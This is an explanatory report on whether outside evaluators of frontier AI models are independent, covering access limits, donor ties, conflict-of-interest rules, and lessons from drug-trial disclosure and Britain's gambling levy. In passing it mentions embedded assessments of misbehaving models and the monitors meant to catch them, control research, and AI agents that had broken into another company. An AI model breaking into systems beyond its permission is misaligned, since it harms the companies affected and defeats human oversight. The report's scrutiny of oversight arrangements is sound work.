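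Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. An evaluator who read such messages could discover a problem that nobody had thought to ask about. Michael Wagner had noticed a similar difficulty with Meta's researchers, who seldom volunteered information. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

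Apollo also can't publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week. If the records don't show this and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it can't report what the engineer said. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also withholds the kind of information that outsiders most need insiders to provide. The engineer may already be wary of talking after OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October.

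Transluce's most restrictive term is probably the ban on publishing results about internal-only models. Embedding is supposed to reveal dangers that arise before release, yet the public will hear only about released models. The board committee will receive the results about internal models, but it belongs to the foundation that controls OpenAI.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends settling access rights before a review begins, so that a developer can't restrict them partway through. By December, Apollo was complaining of a similar restriction. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo accused OpenAI of narrowing the pilot, and quotes Apollo's head of research as saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI had said it would give Apollo models, training records,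 monitoring information and staff support. Mowshowitz points out that nobody forced OpenAI to let these groups in, and considers the four investigations valuable even though they don't fulfil the pledge.

### Rules on money and conflicts of interest

The Forum published a standard for evaluators, *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, in December 2025, before the companies made their pledges. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance*, and will use AEF-1 to describe its working conditions at OpenAI. So evaluators wrote the main rules for judging their own independence. Doctors and accountants also write rules for their own professions, but a regulator or a court can usually step in when those rules are too weak.

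Under AEF-1, a company must not have organisational or financial control over an evaluator testing its system. The evaluator must publish a conflict-of-interest policy and disclose potential conflicts relevant to each evaluation. A checklist covers particular ties, such as shares and current jobs.

Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* allows the organisation to accept money from AI companies, even for evaluations, but requires it to disclose that funding. As of November 2026, it had done no paid evaluations. Transluce can also accept free computing credits if it discloses them in the research that used them. It refuses funding that would give a funder editorial control or rule out an area of research, and it holds no shares in AI developers. Staff may not evaluate a developer if they work there or have a significant financial interest in it, directly or through a spouse or dependant.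 They must report other potential conflicts, but the policy sets no waiting period for people who recently left a company.

METR has taken no payment for its recent assessments of Anthropic. Anthropic did give it free use of its models, which METR mostly used to analyse data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Free computing is a smaller concern than a fee because it can't be used to pay staff. But an evaluator that couldn't afford the work without it still depends on the company.

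METR's editorial control has varied by project. When METR (2026) summarised its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved the final version for Anthropic's own report on the model. For a longer assessment in November, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that redactions had been made and whether they affected important findings. Apollo Research has a similar right at OpenAI, which can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right "meta-transparency", the freedom to explain publicly what limited the work. Epoch AI lacked that freedom with FrontierMath because it needed OpenAI's permission to name its sponsor.

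### Bak-Coleman's case against the evaluators

The most detailed criticism of these arrangements comes from Joseph Bak-Coleman, who led the study of company ties in social media research. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) writes that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities that help create and support evaluators. He maps these links across the Forum's members and notes a few exceptions, such as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

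He adds that people move freely between the companies, the charities and the evaluators. One of his examples is Page Hedley, who advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, worked for the grant-maker Longview Philanthropy and now runs the evaluator Guidelight. Careers like this show that the organisations share a small pool of people, but not which way any influence runs. A former employee may feel loyal to a company or may have left because they distrusted it. Few people other than current and former employees know how these companies work from the inside.

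His third premise is that independence depends on how a reasonable outsider would see the evaluator. He takes this test from METR's own policy, which asks staff whether "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" would have materially less trust in an assessment if METR published all the details. He asks whether readers would trust a group called "Cleaner Futures" to evaluate oil companies if its money came from a charity funded by investors in BP and Shell. He concludes that the evaluators may have manufactured only the appearance of independence.

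METR's test, as Bak-Coleman quotes it, covers conflicts of interest among staff who work on an assessment. He also applies it to donors, which is sensible but doesn't show that METR broke its own rule. The test also measures trust rather than bias, so an evaluator could fail it and still report every result accurately. But governments and the public can't easily repeat an embedded evaluation, so they have to rely mostly on trust.

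People involved with the Forum answered Bak-Coleman by directing him to the AEF-1 standard. His *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) lists five loopholes in it.

AEF-1's checklist has a gap on past and future jobs. It asks whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors", so someone who left OpenAI last month, or has an offer from it, can truthfully answer no. Scientific journals usually ask about past ties too, and *PNAS* covers the previous four years. Bak-Coleman found three cases in which the gap mattered. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then contributed to a METR report that assessed OpenAI, but the report's checklist omits his former job. Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI and later co-wrote a Transluce report on one of the models he had worked on. One person working on METR's assessment of Anthropic was in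 talks with Anthropic about a job.

Bak-Coleman is right about the wording of the question, but AEF-1 also requires evaluators to disclose relevant conflicts, which on any sensible reading would include a job offer. His source in the Anthropic case is the disclosure section of METR's own report, so METR told its readers even though the checklist didn't prompt it to. But a general requirement leaves evaluators to decide what is relevant, and the other two cases suggest that they sometimes leave out recent work. A question about the past four years would be easy to add. OpenAI's protocols for the four assessors include a section on conflict disclosures and "cool off periods", so the company has at least recognised the problem.

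His second objection is that AEF-1 rules out control by the company under evaluation but not by its competitors. The text supports him here too, though it requires evaluators to disclose any stake that a competitor holds. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. Bak-Coleman doesn't claim that Anthropic controls Goodfire, and a minority investor often has little say. If the investment had an effect, it would tend to make Goodfire harder on OpenAI. That would still be a bias, though not an obvious case of industry money protecting industry. American heart associations let an expert with ties to a competing manufacturer join the discussion of a guideline, but not vote on the affected recommendations.

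He also thinks AEF-1 is too lenient about family and friends. It covers shares held by a spouse, partner or dependant. In his invented example, an evaluator gives his shares to his sister, who runs the company he is about to assess, and the checklist does not cover this. The general requirement should, but again only if the evaluator recognises the conflict. This loophole looks less serious than the one about jobs, because such family ties are unusual and people often change employers.

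One of the other two objections concerns future access to models, and the other concerns donors with undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Better wording could fix much of the donor problem but hardly any of the access problem.

### Hoping to be invited back

An evaluator who wants to examine next year's model needs the company's agreement, and can infer without being threatened that a harsh report might end its access. The same access dependence affected social media and gambling researchers, but it is more severe for embedded evaluators. A social media researcher can at least study public posts without the company's help.

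Under Transluce's agreement with OpenAI, a six-week pilot starts in early December, and the two intend to follow it with a more complete assessment, with broader access, in early 2027. They have not settled the details, so Transluce may be finishing its report on OpenAI while negotiating with OpenAI over the next assessment. Refusing payment doesn't solve this problem, because Transluce wants access from OpenAI rather than money.

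The open letter's signatories asked for protection against retaliation, but a company can decline to renew an agreement without giving a reason. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) proposes written access terms that last several years and cover renewal. With a three-year agreement, an evaluator could publish an unwelcome report in the first year and still have two years of access left. The temptation to hold back such a report would return in the third year, but by then others could judge the evaluator against its published record. The Federation of American Scientists has gone further and proposed a clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators.

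Companies can invite back the evaluators whose methods tend to produce milder findings, so this industrial selection could affect the field even if no evaluator ever softens a report.

Apollo Research complained about OpenAI in public while its pilot was still under way and it had a lot of access to lose, which is some evidence against the most pessimistic view. Two months earlier, Apollo had warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources. But Apollo was criticising the terms it worked under, which may be easier than publishing a damaging result. Public attention to AI risk was also unusually high, so dropping Apollo would have embarrassed OpenAI, and evaluators may have less protection once journalists lose interest.

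### Donated AI wealth

In 2025, Transluce received 32% of its revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. These were all unrestricted donations, and none came from the companies themselves. Most organisations in this report have disclosed far less about their donors.

The figures probably understate Transluce's dependence on AI wealth, because they count only donors who worked for an AI developer when they gave. They exclude outside investors, as well as anyone who left Anthropic with valuable shares and donated a week later. The proportion of donations from people with a stake in AI companies could therefore be anywhere from about 38% to 100%. Bak-Coleman's complaint is essentially that such stakes are undisclosed, and Transluce could address it by asking large donors whether they own shares in AI developers.

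Whether these employee donations count as industry funding depends on how the term is defined. They don't if it means money that a company can direct. Anthropic can't tell its staff to stop giving to Transluce, and losing one donor would hurt Transluce less than losing a corporate sponsor. The donors also attached no conditions. They may want tough evaluations, since many safety-minded employees worry about what their companies are building.

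The donations count as industry funding if the term means money from people who lose money when the industry does. An employee with $10 million in Anthropic shares would lose $500,000 if a damning report cut the company's value by 5%. The employee has this financial interest whether or not they think about it when donating. Casino companies that gave to gambling research through the NCRG had a similar interest.

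Bak-Coleman expects defenders to reply that some donors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles. Doing so would remove the donor's personal interest, but not the evaluator's. If Anthropic's shares lost half their value and its employees' donations fell in proportion, Transluce would lose 16% of its revenue, even if every donor had given up any claim to the money. An evaluator in that position has a small financial reason to hope that AI companies prosper.

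It therefore makes sense to disclose these donations as industry-linked, since a reasonable outsider could suspect that they influence an evaluator's judgement. Studies that measure bias should count them separately from company grants, because a company can withdraw its support after an unfavourable report, while hundreds of individual donors would each have to decide to do so.

The distinction will matter more as the sums grow. The chief executive of Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, has projected about $40 billion a year in new philanthropy. If even 1% of that went to AI safety research, the field would get $400 million a year from it, roughly ten times the total budget of the Alignment Project. Evaluators who refused all money linked to AI would be competing for the same experts with groups that could pay several times as much.

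An evaluator can also have ties to both the company it is evaluating and a competitor. When Transluce assesses OpenAI, it has five times as much money from Anthropic's staff as from OpenAI's. Its policy requires it to disclose both sources when it publishes, which leaves readers to judge whether the money might bias the report, and in which direction.

### Donors who agree about the risks

If every donor sold their AI shares, the financial conflict would disappear, but evaluators would still depend on a fairly small group of people with similar ideas about which risks matter. Bak-Coleman traces much of the funding to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, and says the money is nominally aimed at AI safety and threats to humanity's existence. He also dismisses predictions that AI will destroy humanity as "crank claims", so his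 disagreement with the evaluators is partly about which risks are real. Someone who takes those predictions seriously could reject that part of his criticism and still accept his points about job offers.

Donor funding raises a worry about agenda bias. Coefficient Giving, for example, gave a grant to Redwood Research, which works on control, or limiting the damage from misaligned AI. Delaney and colleagues had found no company papers on control, though companies have since taken it up. Funding this work may well have shifted research towards a topic that companies had neglected. People worried about misaligned AI will see this as a good use of philanthropy, but those more worried about teenagers who depend on chatbots may see a small group of donors deciding what counts as safety.

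Three of OpenAI's four embedded assessments concern misbehaving models or the systems meant to catch them, and Goodfire's work on training runs is closely related. None examines how ChatGPT affects its users. This focus fits the donors' interests, but OpenAI chose it for this first phase and had its own reasons to want help with agents that had broken into another company. The evidence can't show whose preferences mattered more, because the company and the donors wanted much the same thing.

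Transluce is a partial exception. It lists child safety and manipulation among its research topics and has published an evaluation of how models behave in conversations about mental health. So donations from AI employees don't confine an evaluator to catastrophic risks. The open letter's signatories, who included a psychologist who studies young people and the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, asked companies to embed evaluators across a range of risks. If later rounds still cover only misalignment, it would be worth asking whether anyone applied to study something else.

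### When evaluators contradicted companies

METR's work at Anthropic is the best test so far of whether an evaluator is willing to publish unwelcome findings. Between August and October 2026, the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, using about fifteen interviews and a review of internal data.

In August, Anthropic said in a public document that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version and conceded that the figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one important indicator implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section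 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. NPR reports that the estimate led some people in the field to call for new regulation.

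This is good evidence that an unpaid evaluator can publicly correct a company that controls its access, but weaker evidence about how much bad news an evaluator will publish. Amodei had already named AI-driven acceleration as a main concern, so METR was disagreeing with Anthropic over how to describe a problem the company had raised. Investors may also welcome news of fast progress.

Readers also had to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information could help other developers move faster, which is a legitimate worry when the subject is how to speed up AI research. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, which is much better than leaving the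 gaps unmarked, but nobody outside can check whether the hidden evidence supports the conclusion.

The companies participating in METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* similarly approved which non-public information METR could reveal. A company that can withhold evidence but not change conclusions has less power than Meta had over the election studies, because Meta could refuse a study's design before anyone ran the study. But the company can still make an unwelcome conclusion much less persuasive by withholding evidence for it.

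None of these cases tests whether evaluators will publish findings their donors dislike. METR's dispute was with a company it takes no money from, and Apollo's dispute was about access. A highly critical Transluce report on Anthropic would be more informative, since Anthropic's employees supplied almost a third of Transluce's revenue. It would also be informative if a large donor kept funding Transluce after such a report.

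## Drug trials: disclosure and registration

Evaluators such as Transluce disclose their donors and leave readers to decide how much to trust the results. Medical journals have long asked authors for similar disclosures, and since about 2000 many researchers have also registered their trials by putting the plans on a public record. Researchers have measured bias far more often in medicine than in gambling or AI research, so medicine offers the best test of whether disclosure or registration reduces it.

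### Sponsored and independent trials

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence, combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. These papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

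Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to find that the sponsor's product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If half of independent studies had favourable results and half had favourable conclusions, about 64% of sponsored studies would have favourable results and 67% would have favourable conclusions. Only four papers compared findings on harm, too few to show a difference in either direction.

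The usual quality checks didn't explain the gap. Sponsored studies did about as well as the others at assigning patients to treatments at random, concealing the assignment, keeping track of everyone and reporting all the outcomes they measured. They did better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment.

A company can pass all these checks and still choose an easy comparison for its drug. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials compared the company's drug with a placebo, another of its own drugs or a different dose of the same drug. Even a flawless trial of this kind would not show that a competitor's drug works better. Companies can also describe their results too favorably. Cochrane's reviewers found that conclusions agreed with results less often in sponsored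 studies than in other studies. One of the reviewers, Lisa Bero, said there is no validated way to detect such "subtle but systematic biases" (Medical Xpress, 2017).

Some of the gap may come from the choice of what to test rather than from bias. A company that pays for an expensive trial has usually picked a drug it expects to succeed, while a public funder may prefer questions that doctors are undecided about.

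More recent trials show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with industry funding. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry, compared with 80% of those with mixed funding. Frequently cited trials aren't typical, though, and trials of drugs that fail may be cited less.

### The questions companies fund

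Comparing the results of trials can't reveal which trials nobody ran. In a 2018 review, described in the University of Sydney's *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018), Alice Fabbri and colleagues looked for evidence that several industries influence what gets studied. They found 36 articles, including 19 in which researchers had counted topics by funder. In those 19, industry tended to favour work on things it could sell. Drug and device companies funded research on products with high potential income, and food companies funded more research on single nutrients, which they can add to a product and advertise, than on whole diets.

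Seven articles used internal documents from the tobacco, alcohol, sugar and mining industries. Companies had used conferences and committees to promote research agendas that supported their policy positions and protected them from lawsuits. The other ten articles drew on surveys and interviews. Researchers with industry money tended to move towards applied work with commercial uses, and researchers' opinions on industry's role mostly corresponded to whether they accepted its money.

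This is good evidence that research agendas and funding are correlated in many industries, but most of the counts were taken at a single point in time, so they can't show whether funders chose researchers who already shared their interests or changed what researchers studied. Drug companies can also be expected to study drugs. The harm depends on whether anyone else funds the neglected questions, so Fabbri and colleagues recommend more independent funding as well as disclosure of a company's part in choosing the question.

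### Advisers who disclose a conflict

*The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah) points out that policymakers nearly always choose disclosure as at least part of the answer to conflicts of interest. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested disclosure in an experiment with jars of coins.

In one experiment, researchers assigned 147 students to be advisers or estimators. Advisers examined six jars of money closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, read one adviser's written suggestion and guessed the value. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator guessed accurately, but others earned more when the estimator guessed too high. In half of the groups with this conflict of interest, estimators also saw a note in large type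 below the suggestion explaining how the adviser was paid.

Cain, in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, a dissertation with the same title, gives the averages. The jars were worth $18.16 on average.

| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
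| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Advisers inflated their suggestions by another $4.00 once their conflict was disclosed. Estimators discounted the advice more when they knew about the conflict, guessing $6.02 below it on average instead of $3.35. But this extra correction of $2.67 was smaller than the extra exaggeration, so they made larger errors. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate more because they expect listeners to discount the advice, or because they feel entitled to mislead someone who has been warned.

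The differences in earnings just missed statistical significance, and students tended to underestimate the jars' value, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth. Cain therefore describes a second experiment, in which 261 people estimated the prices of four houses that had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000. Conflicted advisers suggested $236,137 on average without disclosure and $255,394 with it. Estimators discounted the advice significantly this time, but disclosure had again increased exaggeration, even in a more familiar task. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) later examined when and why disclosure backfires.

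Other experiments have had more encouraging results, partly because real advisers face feedback, sanctions and professional norms. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy gave advisers in a coin-jar game reputations to protect. They suggest that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) reply that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying.

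Scientists have less freedom than the advisers in the coin-jar experiments, because the data limit what a paper can plausibly claim. The experiments are more relevant to the parts of a paper where authors have discretion, such as its conclusions, and to policy advice, where readers have little to rely on except the expert's judgement.

### How doctors read funding statements

Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) tested how funding disclosures affect the way doctors judge drug trials. According to a summary by NEJM, a medical journal, 269 of the 503 American internal medicine specialists they approached took part. Each read summaries of three trials of imaginary drugs for high cholesterol, diabetes and angina. The team randomly varied how rigorous each trial was and which funder the summary named: none, the National Institutes of Health (NIH, a public agency), or a drug company with financial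 ties to the lead author.

The doctors could tell which trials had better methods and trusted those trials more. But when the methods were equally good, the doctors had less confidence in a company-funded trial and were less willing to prescribe the drug it tested. They trusted NIH-funded trials most. An accompanying editorial, *Believe the data*, criticised this distrust of industry trials.

The doctors had some reason to discount sponsored trials. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* argues that readers can't see withheld data, unpublished trials or ghostwriting, so discounting can be rational if these are more common in sponsored research. Cochrane's results support this, since the gap between sponsored and independent studies remained even though their methods looked equally good. But it is hard to know how much to discount. If Cochrane's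 1.27 ratio were entirely due to bias, independent researchers would have found 100 favourable results for every 127 in sponsored studies, so about a fifth of the sponsored studies' favourable results would be suspect. A doctor can't tell from a funding statement whether a particular trial is among them.

Other experiments found that doctors hardly reacted to funding disclosures. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019) sent Dutch psychiatrists one of four versions of a summary of an invented drug trial, and 395 completed the survey. They rated the summary's credibility at 4.64 out of 10 when it disclosed company funding and 4.76 when it didn't, a difference that could easily be chance. Yet they strongly agreed that a drug company can influence results (8.0 out of 10). *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*,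 a randomised trial with general practitioners, also found no evidence of a large effect on their confidence.

Differences in study design may explain some of the disagreement. The American doctors each read three summaries and could notice that the funders differed, whereas the Dutch psychiatrists read only one. Tijdink and colleagues also deliberately gave their invented trial weaknesses, such as a short follow-up and no blinding, so readers may have distrusted it regardless of who funded it.

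Disclosure can be useful even when few people read it. Drexel University's *Two-Thirds of Americans See Docs Who Got Paid by Drug Companies* compares the rest of the country with three states where companies' payments to doctors had been public for some time. In those states, 34% of people saw a doctor who had received payments, compared with 66% elsewhere, although only 12% of people in the study knew they could look up the payments. The researchers suspect that doctors turned down payments that would have been made public. This evidence is only suggestive, because doctors in the three states may have differed before the disclosure laws.

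A federal law requires companies to report their payments to doctors, and the government publishes them in a searchable database, so the record doesn't depend on each doctor's memory or honesty. A similar database of AI companies' payments to academics would make it easier to find undeclared ties like those in social media research.

### Heart trials before and after registration

Registration limits what researchers can do, whereas a funding statement only alerts readers to possible bias. Before they know the results, researchers record a trial's main outcome and methods in a public database, such as the American registry ClinicalTrials.gov. Trials usually measure several outcomes, and some can look favorable by chance. If a drug does nothing and a team measures ten unrelated outcomes, the chance that at least one shows a significant benefit at the usual statistical threshold is about 22%.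 Without registration, the team could present that outcome as the one the trial was designed to test.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all supported by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%) reported a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published from 2000 onwards (8%). Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication, but none of the earlier ones.

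The later trials also show how much the choice of outcome could matter. In 12 of the 25, researchers found a significant benefit on a heart-related outcome other than the main one. If researchers had been free to make that the main outcome, as many as 14 of the 25 trials (56%) could have reported success, almost the same share as before 2000.

Kaplan and Irvin say their study can't establish that registration ended a long period of exaggerated results. Every trial in the later group was registered and every trial in the earlier group was not, so anything else that changed around 2000 could have caused the fall in positive results. They rule out some explanations fairly well. About the same share of trials used a placebo in both periods, and nearly all of the institute's large trials are published, so unpublished trials can't account for much of the fall. Other explanations remain possible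 because ordinary heart care had improved, which left less for a new drug to add, and the institute's own staff had become much more involved in running trials.

The later trials also tended to measure different outcomes. Judging by the main outcomes Kaplan and Irvin list, about 16 of the 30 earlier trials measured something short of serious illness or death, such as blood pressure or artery width, compared with about 4 of the 25 later ones. Such measures are easier to improve and can mislead, as they had with the heart-rhythm drugs. But the change in outcomes doesn't explain the whole fall in reported benefits, because among trials that counted serious illness or deaths, the share reporting a benefit still dropped from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

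Timing is a more serious problem for the explanation that credits registration. Of the 25 later trials, 18 first received funding before 2000, when the registry came into use. Their researchers registered before publishing, but many probably registered after the trial had started. They may have already chosen their main outcome in a private plan and kept to it, in which case registration changed little.

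Companies contributed funding or free drugs to 23 of the 25 later trials, and nearly all of those 23 found no benefit. This suggests that industry support doesn't have to lead to favourable results when a public body leads the trial and its plan is public. Kaplan and Irvin couldn't compare industry sponsorship across the two periods, because papers published before 2000 didn't always report it. Null results are also common in other very large trials. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* covers 120 very large trials, of which 33 (28%) significantly favoured the treatment on the main outcome.

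### Outcomes that change or disappear

A registered plan protects readers only if someone compares it with the published paper. Vedula and colleagues used internal company documents to make this comparison for trials of gabapentin, an epilepsy drug that its makers also promoted for other conditions. In 8 of 12 published trials, the main outcome in the paper differed from the one in the original plan. Outsiders learned of this only because a lawsuit had made the documents public. With a registry, anyone can make the comparison, but a journal still has to refuse or correct a paper that doesn't match.

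Important data can also stay private even when a trial's plan is public. Tijdink and colleagues mention study 329, a company-sponsored antidepressant trial. Other researchers reanalysed its data and found serious side effects that the original paper had not reported. Tijdink and colleagues conclude that registration is not enough without the full plan and the data on individual patients.

Among the most cited trials of 2019 to 2022, 409 had industry funding, and readers could obtain the full plan for 359 of them. Results favoured the sponsor in 90% of those 359 trials and in 84% of the other 50, a difference that could be due to chance. Trials with available plans therefore didn't favour the sponsor less often. The favourable results could still be accurate, since a company can register an easy comparison and then report it honestly.

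Disclosure and registration therefore help with different parts of the problem.

| | Funding statement | Registration |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome bias | Readers can discount a result, but must guess by how much | Outsiders can spot missing trials and changed outcomes |
| Agenda bias | Researchers can count topics by funder | Outsiders can see which trials began, but not which ones nobody proposed |
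| Framing | Readers know whose interests a description may suit | Little effect |
| Access to data, platforms and jobs | Readers can see who received support, but not whom a company refused | Little effect |

Disclosure and registration don't fund trials that no company wants. Even if every gambling study since 2004 had included a complete funding statement and a registered plan, researchers could still have spent those years testing warnings.

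### Funding statements and registration in AI research

AI researchers have adopted disclosure more widely than registration. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, has asked authors since 2020 to declare their funding and any competing interests. Hagendorff and Meding found three conflict-of-interest statements in nearly 11,000 conference papers. Their count ended in 2019, so it is a useful baseline for judging whether the rule worked. Gnewuch and Ruas's sample runs to 2022, and 40% of its papers named no funder. Some of that research will have had no outside funding, and company employees may not think their salaries need declaring. But readers can't tell these cases from omissions unless authors must state that they have nothing to declare, as the journal *Addiction* required.

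Compliance is uneven among evaluators too, as Bak-Coleman showed with the two reports that left out an evaluator's recent work for OpenAI.

Researchers can adopt registration most easily when they study people, because they can follow the procedures of medicine and psychology. OpenAI and MIT registered their ChatGPT trial. The academics who worked with Meta also registered their plans, but those plans did not bind Meta.

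For tests of a model's abilities, the closest counterpart to trial registration is a company publishing in advance the threshold at which results would call for stronger precautions. Outsiders can then check the company's judgement against its own standard, as METR did with Anthropic. But companies can rewrite these policies, as several did with their pledges to pause. This resembles a drug company changing its main outcome during a trial, except that no journal or regulator has to approve the AI company's change.

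A fuller registration would name the exact version of the model, the test, the number of attempts and the score that would count as dangerous, and would commit the company to publishing the result. An AI company could still evade this more easily than a drug company could, because it can test a model privately in an afternoon and then register only the tests that the model passes. A drug trial takes years and involves hundreds of patients and doctors, so it is hard to run in secret first. An embedded evaluator could look for unregistered runs in the AI company's records if the agreement gives the evaluator access to them.

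## Levies and centrally paid auditors

A drug company can disclose every payment and register every trial and still decide which researchers get its money. Compulsory levies and centrally paid auditors stop companies from choosing who receives their money. Under a levy, companies in an industry must by law pay money that another body distributes. Under central payment, a third party pays the auditors and decides which company each one inspects. Britain introduced a levy on gambling in 2025, and economists have tested centrally paid auditors at factories in India.

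### Britain's gambling levy

*The Gambling Levy Regulations 2025* came into force on 6 April 2025 and ended the system of voluntary donations to GambleAware. Online operators pay 1.1% of their gross gambling yield, the money they keep after paying out winnings, and betting shops pay 0.5%. According to Racing Post's *Independent bookmakers face 'hammer blow' from new statutory levy on gambling operators*, the government set both rates higher than it had first proposed so that it could collect £90 million to £100 million a year.

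The levy raised just under £120 million in its first year, according to the government's guidance, *Statutory gambling levy*. A minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Gambling* (2025) puts the share from online and other remote operators at about 83%. Half of the levy goes to treatment, 30% to prevention and 20% to research. The research share, about £24 million, goes to the Gambling Commission and to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which includes the seven research councils.

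UKRI expects to spend £20 million to £25 million a year on gambling research until 2030. The old trust planned to spend roughly £530,000 on research in 2013–14. At that rate, it would have taken almost 38 years to spend £20 million. Public funders had not filled the gap. UKRI estimates that the research councils awarded about £2 million in total for gambling research between 2019 and the start of the levy.

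An operator can't stop paying just because it dislikes a study, but the size of the levy still depends on how much people gamble. If research led to policies that cut gambling losses by 10%, research's share of the levy would fall by about £2.4 million. UKRI funds every field of science, so it has less reason to worry about this than a lottery ministry would. New Zealand avoids most of the problem. GREO explains that its health ministry first proposes a budget for reducing gambling harm, and a formula then sets the levy rate for each type of gambling.

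Under UKRI's *Gambling harms research grants*, a call for proposals worth up to £2 million each, gambling operators that pay the levy can't receive grants or add their own funding. UKRI also doesn't expect researchers to hold funding from these operators and the levy at the same time. It makes exceptions for brief, specific dealings with a company, such as getting access to its data, if UKRI approves them in advance and the company neither funds nor co-writes the research.

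These rules leave two gaps. A researcher can take a bookmaker's money again once the levy grant ends, and may be careful not to offend a future funder. The levy also gives nobody a right to operators' records. An applicant who has arranged to use an operator's data must include a letter of support from whoever controls it, so an operator can still block a study by refusing. When France legalised online gambling in 2010, it required operators to give all their data to the regulator, which shares it with health researchers.

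### Researchers with earlier industry money

UKRI's first large levy-funded project was a research centre worth up to £10 million. In the summer of 2025, campaigners and some academics objected to the call for applications. Times Higher Education's *Gambling research 'at risk of going backwards' despite new levy* (2025) reports that the call described partnerships with outside organisations as essential and listed "industry" among them. UKRI revised the call seven times in less than two months and said it had meant businesses of any kind. Will Prochaska, who directs the Coalition to End Gambling Ads, said that UKRI's list of topics and its first rules on conflicts looked like the gambling industry's own work.

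Some academics wanted to bar people whom GambleAware had funded from receiving levy grants for at least three years. Rebecca Cassidy, who led the *Fair Game* study, said a five-year delay was generally good practice for anyone who had taken money from an industry whose harms they study. John McAlaney, a psychologist at Bournemouth University, replied that a ban would stop nearly all established scholars from continuing their work, because it was hard to think of a gambling researcher who had not received GambleAware money. He compared the charity to a research council for gambling.

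UKRI (2025) agreed with McAlaney, reasoning that researchers had few other sources of money before the levy, so excluding organisations purely because of earlier funding would be wrong. Applicants must explain how they will manage conflicts of interest, and reviewers fill in a special declaration of interests. A group of public health researchers still thought the safeguards so weak that the research would "lead to more harm" (Focus Gaming News, *Researchers claim studies funded by new UK gambling levy could have conflict*). The gambling minister, Baroness Twycross, responded that the levy's board would prevent conflicts of interest (Focus Gaming News, *UK gambling minister says levy board will prevent conflicts of interest*).

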